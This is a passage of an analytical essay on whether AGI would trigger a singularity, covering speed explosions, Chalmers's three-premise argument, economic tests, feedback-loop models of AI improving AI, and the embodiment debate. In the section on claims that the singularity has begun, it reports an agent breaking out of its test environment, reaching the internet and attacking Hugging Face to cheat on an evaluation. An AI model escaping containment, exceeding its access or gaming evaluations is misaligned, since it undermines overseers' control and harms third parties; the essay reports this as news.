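Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes one mechanism that could make doubling times halve, which he calls a speed explosion. Suppose it takes two years of thinking to design a computer chip that is twice as fast, and that the designers are AI systems running on the chips they design. The first new chip takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the whole series is over within four years. Chalmers traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff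 in 1985.

A speed explosion could happen without anything becoming more intelligent. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight. Chalmers therefore treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as separate ideas, though he thinks they work well together.

### What is left once there are limits

No physical quantity can reach infinity. Computers need energy and materials, signals can't travel faster than light, and only a finite amount of energy and material is within reach at any date. An equation that predicts an infinite value on a certain date will therefore stop being accurate before that date.

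World population is a real example. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in *Science* that its growth over two thousand years fitted a runaway curve rather well. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen a long way since, because people had fewer children. So a runaway pattern can hold for centuries and still stop well before its end date, for reasons unrelated to the laws of physics.

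The speed explosion is fragile in the same way. Suppose a factory needs three months to make each new chip, however fast the designers think. The generations then take two years and three months, one year and three months, nine months, and so on, down towards a minimum of three months. Runaway growth becomes ordinary exponential growth, although a quantity that doubles every three months still grows sixteenfold in a year.

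Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm, draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Hawkins argues that exponential growth uses up resources exponentially and that there are always limits, so there will be "no singularity, no runaway growth in intelligence". Such limits do rule out infinite growth, but they don't rule out runaway growth, just as the limited amount of uranium in a bomb doesn't prevent it from exploding.

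What matters is how far away the limit is. We can add a ceiling K to the equation:

dx/dt = x²(1 − x/K)

The percentage growth rate now rises until x is half of K, and then falls. If K is three times the starting level, growth speeds up only slightly before it begins to slow. If K is a million times the starting level, x doubles almost nineteen times before the slowdown starts.

Chalmers thinks that human thought is unlikely to be near the physical limits, so machines could go far beyond it. This seems right for speed, since signals travel much faster in a chip than along a nerve. It is harder to judge for intelligence, because nobody has a scale for measuring its upper limit. Chalmers mostly uses "singularity" for Good's process of machines designing better machines, whether or not anything heads towards infinity, so accepting limits does little to weaken the idea in this sense.

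### An event or a period

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the word "singularity" for a gradual change. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), he denies that powerful AI will spring from a technological "big bang". He expects machines to become more intelligent with each generation under ordinary economic and social pressures, while people build some of the same technology into their own bodies. He concludes that the singularity "will be a period, not an event", a phrase he had already used for a talk the year before, according to IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*.

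Kurzweil also calls the singularity a period, but he means one of extremely rapid change. Brooks's version has no explosion and no obvious horizon, so it is hard to see why it needs a special name. The same problem arises when Demis Hassabis uses the word for "the era that we're in."

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens by declaring that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", which is hard to reconcile with its later claim that the singularity happens "bit by bit". Altman argues that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is "one smooth curve". He is right about exponentials, but an exponential curve has no threshold, so it can't show that we have passed an event horizon.

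The two claims are compatible. Someone falling through the event horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual, even though they could never get out. AI might likewise have passed a point of no return without anything seeming unusual at the time, but Altman would then need evidence of this other than the curve.

Parts of the essay also describe something faster than exponential growth. Altman says that AI already helps people build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He adds that if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different". A lasting rise in the percentage growth rate would be a threshold, even if daily life felt calm.

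Transpolitica, by contrast, requires a radical discontinuity that takes a decade at most, and Vinge talks about days or months. The runaway curve in the table is smooth at every date before the last, so smoothness doesn't settle who is right. It is more useful to compare the length of the transition with the time people need to respond. Most democracies would have at least two elections in which to respond to a ten-year transition but none during a two-day one, even though ten years might look like a single moment to a future historian.

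Even Vinge accepted that a singularity might be hard to recognise. In his contribution to the special report that Zorpette and Horgan introduced, he discussed Brooks's suggestion that it might happen without our noticing. Vinge thought that if humanity, together with its networks and databases, became a superhuman being, people could still argue about whether anything had happened.

### Claims that it has begun

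Elon Musk announced the singularity at least three times in 2026. In January he said that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he described as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026). This is a claim about irreversibility, which is different from all three of Yudkowsky's ideas. Printing was probably irreversible too, but it didn't cause an intelligence explosion. Musk also said that AI was growing "exponentially", which, taken literally, rules out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

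In February, Musk called a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). His claim is closest to Vinge's idea of a network that wakes up. But agents can exchange messages without becoming more intelligent, so the network's existence is weak evidence that it is waking up.

Musk made the third announcement in July. Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Musk replied to a post about this and other advances with "We are in the Singularity". Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, had pointed out in March that Musk once predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. His bad record is a good reason to ask for evidence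 of his latest claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

Altman made his own remark about being in the singularity that same month. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, Altman thinks the transformation can begin while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, so each new AI ability could count as another sign of it. But it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against this version.

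Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the July breakout didn't qualify as a singularity. He said that escaping and getting out of control would be part of one, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to "self-sustain". The agent had been working on a task that people gave it, and OpenAI could still shut it down. These are good reasons to deny that it had become independent, but they don't rule out runaway progress, since AI that obeyed every instruction could still help its owners build better AI ever faster. Jackson's condition that AI must sustain itself is the independence version of the claim about embodiment.

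None of these remarks includes the most useful measurement, a series of doubling times for some quantity that matters. If the doubling times were getting shorter, the claims would have some support, at least while the pattern lasted.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for this kind of evidence in economic statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) defines the singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth speed up sharply and keep speeding up. Whether this can happen depends largely on how easily information and computing can replace the economy's other inputs.

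Suppose the price of computing halves. If businesses respond by buying more than twice as much, computing takes a larger share of their spending. As this continues, computing, the fastest-improving part of the economy, becomes most of the economy, and overall growth rises. If they buy less than twice as much, computing's share shrinks, and growth depends more and more on whatever computers can't supply, just as a restaurant with free, perfect accounting software still has to pay for food and cooks.

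Nordhaus turned this reasoning into several tests. If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be speeding up. Capital, such as machines, buildings and software, should be taking a rising share of national income at the expense of labour, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. In the American data, both shares were rising, but too slowly to produce a singularity for many decades, and productivity growth had slowed. Most of the tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

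The data are from before ChatGPT, so they don't show whether AI has changed the results since. The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them with new figures. The results need careful interpretation, since capital's share of income can rise for other reasons, such as companies facing less competition. The tests also suit Kurzweil's idea much better than Vinge's, because decades of accelerating change would show up in the productivity statistics, but a transition that took a few days would be over before anyone published that quarter's figures.

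## Whether AGI would bring a singularity

Economic statistics can only show a singularity that is already under way. To judge whether AGI would start one, we have to look at AI doing the research that improves AI. I. J. Good thought this step would follow automatically once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that he also assumed the step can be repeated, with each machine designing the next. An explosion needs a long series of improved designs, since a single one is ordinary progress.

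### Three premises and the objections to them

Chalmers turned Good's idea into a formal argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
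3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone who expects each step to take forty years could accept the whole argument. It supports eventual superintelligence better than it supports the sudden change Vinge had in mind. To argue for a fast change, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

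Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so we should eventually be able to simulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses those processes. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. If Chen and colleagues are right that current language models are generally intelligent, human-level AI arrived in about half that time.

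The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Simulating a brain isn't extendible either, because a more accurate simulation only gets closer to the original brain. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

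A newer objection is that language models learned mostly from human writing, so this method might stop improving them at around the human level. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take this seriously. They expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, and they think people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for superhuman systems. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly solved this by having models make many attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. It is harder to see how this would work in biology, where checking an answer may require a long and expensive experiment.

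The third premise is the most controversial. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. After forty-nine generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

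Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He says the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that large gains would continue. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but didn't design computers. Thorstad is right that one example is far too little evidence. However, Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for one type of AI, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

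Arguments about a singularity also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that an argument that works on one scale will fail on another, such as its logarithm. One of Thorstad's objections has the same problem. He argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

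Chalmers avoids having to measure intelligence by restating the argument in terms of any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Other abilities might not improve along with it. An AI might become extremely good at writing AI software without becoming much better at chemistry or diplomacy. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, but he thinks it is less serious than it looks, because an AI that good at writing AI software could write a separate system for chemistry.

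### What could stop it anyway

Each premise also has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, since people might decide not to build AI+ or might outlaw it, and an AI+ might conclude that creating a more intelligent successor was not in its interests.

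Chalmers thinks that if the process stops, the most likely reason is motivation. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not prevent the research, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

Allowing for defeaters makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. If every country enforced a ban on this kind of research, there would be no singularity, but all three premises could still be true.

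### Research that gets harder

Thorstad thinks there are good reasons to doubt the singularity even if nobody tries to stop it. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell.

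AI systems doing research might be faster and have better memories than human researchers, but Thorstad argues that the difficulty of improving AI comes from the problem, not from who is working on it. Once the easy improvements have been made, machines would also be left with the harder ones.

A second reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. For AI, Thorstad's examples of slow steps include mining materials, building factories, and generating and distributing electricity. He adds that physical limits will eventually slow any rapid growth, and that the singularity is an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than anyone has given.

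None of this shows that AI research would slow down. Drug research got harder while the number of researchers grew at an ordinary pace, but each improvement in AI could add a great many researchers. Whether AI research slows depends on whether its workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. How much bottlenecks would limit progress depends largely on which part of AI is improving, because some parts can improve without a new factory.

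### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and, with robots, making more chips. The paper gives rough odds that each loop would keep speeding up by itself once AI had taken over the work. It also estimates how much each loop could increase effective computing power before reaching physical limits. This measure counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

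| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Physical work required | Main delay | Odds of speeding up | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | None, beyond keeping existing computers running | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and equipment makers | Experiments, refitting factories and making the chips | Many months | 65% | A millionfold |
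| Chip production | All labour, from mining to running factories | Almost everything | Years to build a factory | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

The odds rise to 75% when the software and chip technology loops operate together, and to 90% when all three do. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

Chip technology involves some physical work, although Forethought classes it as virtual. AI could do the thinking, but hardware experiments take place in the physical world, as Forethought acknowledges, and someone has to install the new equipment. An AGI without robots could therefore run the software loop, but it would need people to do the physical work in the chip technology loop and could do little more than plan and supervise the chip production loop.

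The loop that Forethought considers most likely to accelerate is also the slowest to start, and it is the only one that needs robots to take over the physical work. If the software loop is strong, a rapid transition could happen inside existing data centres before robots mattered much, but if it is weak, AGI might change relatively little until machines could build chip factories. Forethought considers both plausible. In its gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only as industry expands.

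### The condition for software

Whether the software loop speeds up depends on two numbers. Let A be the quality of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much AI research. Let R be the amount of research effort. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from a standard model in the economics of growth:

dA/dt ∝ R^λ × A^(1−β)

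Here λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, research effort is proportional to the quality of the software. (This simple version ignores the computing needed for experiments.) Replacing R with A gives

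dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings therefore get shorter only if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1.

If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r = 2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, times as long as the one before. If the first takes three months, ten doublings, which improve the software about a thousandfold, take about ten months. If λ = 1 and β = 2, then r = 0.5, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the first again takes three months, ten doublings take about 256 years. In this second case, software improves by the same absolute amount each year, even though AI does all the research and never stops working.

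Equivalently, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles, so researchers can estimate r from history, before AI has taken over any research.

It also shows why falling research productivity is not enough to rule out an explosion. Thorstad cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. From 1971 to 2014, the research needed to sustain it grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about twenty-one times. By this crude calculation, r was about 5. Although ideas got much harder to find, researchers whose productivity rose in proportion to the number of transistors would still have made faster and faster progress. The real figure for AI designers would be lower, because chip research also requires expensive equipment.

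### Estimates of r

For AI software, most published estimates of r are just above 1, with wide uncertainty. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start with 1.4, an estimate for computer vision made by the research group Epoch AI. They double it to 2.8 because better training methods also make models more capable, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because the computing available for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would have no new, larger hardware to find algorithms for.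 Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because software research gets harder over time. Several of these adjustments are guesses, and other reasonable guesses could easily put the result below 1.

They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Much of this comes from an immediate speedup when AI takes over the research, which they estimate at 2 to 32 times. In their median case, r also falls as the software approaches its limits, so progress speeds up at first and then slows after a few tenfold improvements. Progress could be enormous during this period without being a singularity in the mathematical sense.

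Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research as a single quantity. The usual models do this, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do some tasks, the people doing them limit the pace of research. If it can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more work. An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

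He estimates the return on capability at 3.45, using data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete half the time. He estimates the return on efficiency at only 1.07. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates extend well below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency, since existing estimates of its growth differ by a factor of about ten.

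### Whether computing power blocks the loop

Tadepalli's model covers the computers that run AI researchers but not the ones they would need for experiments, which may be the most important omission in the debate. However many AI researchers there are, they can't learn which training method works best without enough computers to test the methods.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures how easily thought can replace experiments, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, thought and computing are good substitutes, so researchers short of computing could make up for it by planning more carefully. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the largest systems, the two are barely substitutes at all, so more thinking would achieve little without more computers.

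The family of averages that Fourati used to score AGI shows how much depends on this. Let L be the amount of thinking and C the amount of computing for experiments, with both starting at 1:

speed of research = ((Lᵖ + Cᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

If p is −0.2 and L becomes unlimited while C stays at 1, the speed rises to at most 2⁵, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar maximum of about 30 for this value of p. As p approaches 0, the maximum disappears, which is the case Davidson and Houlden assume. If p is a large negative number, extra thinking achieves almost nothing. At 30 times the original speed, ten years of progress would take four months if ideas got no harder to find. A shortage of computing could therefore prevent runaway growth and still allow a very sudden change.

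Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments and might get better at it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that a handful of innovations may account for much of the measured progress because they work better at larger scales. AI researchers confined to a fixed number of computers would struggle to discover more of these innovations.

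*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds several possible bottlenecks, including data, the computing power needed to train new models, and human labour if AI can do only part of the research. A shortage of computing power is especially relevant to embodiment, because the remedy is more chips, and making chips takes physical work.

### What has happened so far

AI already does a lot of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI could finish in hours or days.

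These percentages measure the share of the work AI does, not the speed of progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing and investment.

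A month later, one of the lab's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). Both statements could be true, even though the second sounds like a reversal. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help might be keeping progress steady, much as extra researchers kept Moore's law going. Circumstances may also have changed between the two statements. Still, an executive's account of the causes is weaker evidence than a measurement, especially when the company is promoting its latest models.

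Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is an outside measure of AI progress that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about four months, but it came roughly two months after GPT-6 Astra set the previous record. This might be the start of an acceleration, or Fable 5.2 might just be an unusually good model. The index can't show how much of the progress came from AI researchers and how much from more computing, staff or money.

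*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) explains that even several good generations would not settle the matter, because a bigger improvement in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner, and checking that each new system is better may take more resources. Shrinking doubling times would be better evidence, but only if researchers measured them for software alone, with computing power held constant, and nobody has published such a series. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

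### AGI with and without a singularity

AGI could arrive without a singularity. If r is 0.5, a system could match people at every cognitive task and take over all AI research, and progress would still slow after the initial jump. A shortage of chips or a strict law could also slow progress. If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI is already here, we have AGI without a singularity for now.

A singularity could also start with systems that don't meet a definition of AGI. Chalmers notes that a self-improving machine need not begin at the human level, as long as it can design something better than itself. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though AI never takes over the last few research tasks, provided the share left to people shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because it is digital and has clear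 measures of success. A system that excelled at AI research but couldn't understand speech would not meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. That gap might not last long, since the system could design a successor that understands speech early on.

In the familiar story, AGI comes first and causes the singularity, but both could also happen without that causal link. AGI might arrive when the feedback loop of AI improving AI software is too weak to produce a singularity, and one might follow decades later from robots building chip factories.

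There might be neither AGI nor a singularity if progress stalled for lack of data or computing power, or if governments stopped it early. Under the stricter definitions of AGI, this outcome could also include a world with extremely capable AI that never learned to do a few ordinary things. Under the definition used by Chen and colleagues, AGI may already exist, which would rule this outcome out.

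Whether AGI could arrive without a singularity depends partly on the definitions used. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed defining AGI as AI with cognitive abilities as general as a person's, and autonomous AGI as AGI that can do essentially anything a person can, at least as quickly, on instructions it gives itself. He defined an "AI singularity" as the transition from narrow AI to AGI, which rules out AGI without a singularity by definition.

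Critch's "tech company singularity" happens when a technology company becomes able to lead the world in almost any industry within about a year of its board and chief executive deciding to do so. Critch thinks this could come before or after AGI, and in 2022 forecast that it would happen between 2027 and 2033. Like AGI, it is a level of ability, and it doesn't imply that progress would keep getting faster. But the ability belongs to a company, which can hire people, so a company that set out to lead the world in shipbuilding could let AI do the planning and still employ human welders.

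## Whether general intelligence needs a body

AI without robots could take over AI research only if a system with no body can be intelligent enough to do it. The precondition version of the claim about embodiment seems to rule this out, but people who say that intelligence needs a body may mean any of three things:

- The strong thesis: nothing without a body can be generally intelligent.
- The developmental thesis: a system needs a body to acquire general intelligence, but could keep it after losing the body.
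- The practical thesis: AI could become generally intelligent without a body, but training on data from robots is the best way to get there.

Much of the present debate draws on three arguments from the last century. All three were made against programs that applied hand-written rules to symbols, so it isn't obvious how much of them applies to AI that learns from examples.

### Dreyfus on bodily skill

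The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued roughly as follows:

1. Intelligent behaviour depends on recognising patterns and seeing what is relevant in new situations.
2. People do this by grasping the whole first, and the whole gives the details their meaning.
3. This grasp is a bodily skill, a readiness to move and respond, which nobody can write down as rules.
4. A digital computer can only apply explicit rules to separately defined pieces of data.
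5. So no digital computer can be intelligent in the way people are.

His example for the second premise is reaching for a glass of water and getting milk. The first sip tastes of neither, and you can tell whether the milk is fresh or sour only after you guess that it is milk. For the third premise, he describes learning to drive or dance. Beginners follow rules slowly and awkwardly, until at some point they "transfer control to the body".

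Dreyfus also used speech recognition as an example, which makes his argument easier to test. The machines of the time could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns and became unreliable beyond that, partly because people hear the same sound differently depending on the meaning they expect. He thought further progress towards a machine that types what it hears was unlikely, but phones now do this routinely.

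Only the fourth premise failed. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart trace the idea of thought as rule-following to Hobbes, for whom reason was "nothing but reckoning", and to Leibniz, who hoped to give every object its own number. A neural network also reckons, in that it does arithmetic, but nobody writes it a rule for recognising the word "milk". Training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs are right, and it learns to use the rest of the sentence to interpret an unclear sound. Dreyfus was right that recognition depends on the whole, but wrong that this requires a body.

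Dreyfus's conclusion is stronger than the strong thesis. He thought a digital computer running hand-written rules would fail, "even one on wheels", and the only artificial body he clearly allowed for was one made of parts sufficiently like ours. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had already mocked his claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against human players.

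### Harnad on meaning

Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them.

1. A pure symbol system handles symbols only by their shapes, according to rules.
2. Explaining symbols with more symbols never reaches what any of them means.
3. So some symbols must get their meaning from a connection to things that aren't symbols.
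4. In people, the senses provide this connection.
5. So a pure symbol system doesn't understand its own symbols, whatever it can do with them.

Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would find that every definition led only to more characters they didn't understand. Harnad says in a note that access to all of Chinese literature would not help either. Learning from that literature alone would be close to how a language model learns from text.

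He proposes starting with an internal copy of the pattern that an object casts on the senses. A learned detector then keeps only the features that distinguish, say, horses from mules and donkeys. The name attached to the detector is a grounded symbol, and other symbols can be grounded by defining them in terms of it. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes and has read that a zebra is a horse with stripes could identify a zebra on first seeing one.

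Harnad's argument is more about senses than bodies. He mentions a history of interaction with objects, but he deliberately leaves out motor skills, and a fixed camera might provide much of what his scheme needs. He also says that neural networks don't have the grounding problem as long as they are not intended as symbol systems, and he suggests using them to learn the detectors. A network trained on pictures with captions does something very similar.

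Harnad limits the argument to explaining minds. He would see no reason to require that symbols mean anything to the machine if symbols alone produced all the performance AI researchers wanted, though he expects grounding to help with robotics and machine vision. Most definitions of AGI are based on performance, so his argument gives the strong thesis very little support. It fits better with a developmental thesis about the senses, or with the practical thesis.

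### Brooks on starting with simple creatures

Rodney Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, took his argument from the history of life.

1. Evolution needed about three billion years to get from single cells to fish, but writing is less than 5,000 years old and expert knowledge only a few hundred.
2. So moving around and sensing well enough to survive is the hard part, and reasoning is fairly simple for a creature that can already do this.
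3. Symbols that lack this foundation will not fit the sensors and motors that have to use them.
4. So engineers should build complete creatures that act in the physical world, and add abilities in layers.

Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers of control. The bottom layer treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, stronger for closer obstacles, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. The second layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds, so that Allen wandered. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them. The bottom layer kept running while the others were active, so they didn't have to handle collisions. He summed up the approach as "the world is its own best model", since a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings doesn't need a detailed internal picture of them.

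The second premise is the weak one, because the time evolution took shows how hard something was for natural selection, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers. Brooks considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and AI could start with them. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own, but that only shows symbols were a bad way to control the robots of the time.

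AI has since learned to write software and prove theorems, but it still can't do housework reliably. This supports Brooks's view that perception and movement are the harder problem, but it counts against his view that they have to come first.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that creatures can do a startling amount without reasoning, but thought there was a limit to how far they could go without concepts. Brooks and Stein (1993), in *Building Brains for Bodies*, set out to go further by putting the developmental thesis into practice. They planned a robot with vision, hearing and hands that would learn to "think" by gradually building on its bodily experience towards more abstract tasks. The robot, Cog, learned to reach for things and respond to people, but never achieved abstract thought. This is weak evidence against the thesis,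 because Cog was a single project that used 1990s computers.

Brooks treated his approach as a hypothesis for experiments to settle. In 1991 he added an argument like Harnad's, that symbols have no meaning for a system without contact with the physical world. But he conceded that nobody could yet say which approach was necessary, and that for a while researchers could at most show that one was sufficient. His experiments therefore bear mainly on the practical thesis.

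### People who can't move or see

People born with severe disabilities are a better test of the developmental thesis than Stephen Hawking. In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*, the neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, who was blind from birth and had never used her hands. She was intelligent and talkative, and she was widely read because other people had read to her. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used her case against Dreyfus, who replied that she still had a body with feelings and that people could move it around the world. The sociologist Harry Collins concluded instead that taking part in a community of speakers matters much more than having a normal body.

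Evidence also comes from children with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Babies with type 1 become severely weak in their first six months and, without treatment, never sit up by themselves. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, studied 22 children with type 1, some of whom could hardly speak. Their median IQ on a test of picture patterns was 120, and the 13 who completed a language test had normal comprehension. All 22 already had a reliable way to signal yes and no, so the sample left out any children who couldn't communicate.

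Some results are less encouraging. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with very little movement, no early speech and significant cognitive impairment, and suggests that their limited movement and speech may have contributed to the impairment. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (2026) examines a link between fine motor skills and cognitive development in treated children. But such a link could exist because movement helps thinking or because severe disease harms both. The studies are also hard to compare because they use very different tests, as *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* points out.

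If any ability requires movement, spatial ability should. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* gives the reasoning: babies who start to crawl have to pay attention to how their surroundings are arranged. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested a similar idea with pairs of kittens raised in the dark. One kitten walked in a circle while a harness and beam carried the other around with it, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to put out its paws as a surface approached, though the other caught up within days once it could move freely. Movement appears to affect spatial reasoning less in people. One study found that children with spinal muscular atrophy type 2, who can sit but not walk, had no difficulty with complex spatial relations.

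So a person can become generally intelligent without ever handling much. But these people have brains that evolved to control bodies, and they can feel touch, hunger and pain. Their cases can't show whether a mind with no bodies anywhere in its history could become generally intelligent.

### Simulated bodies and borrowed experience

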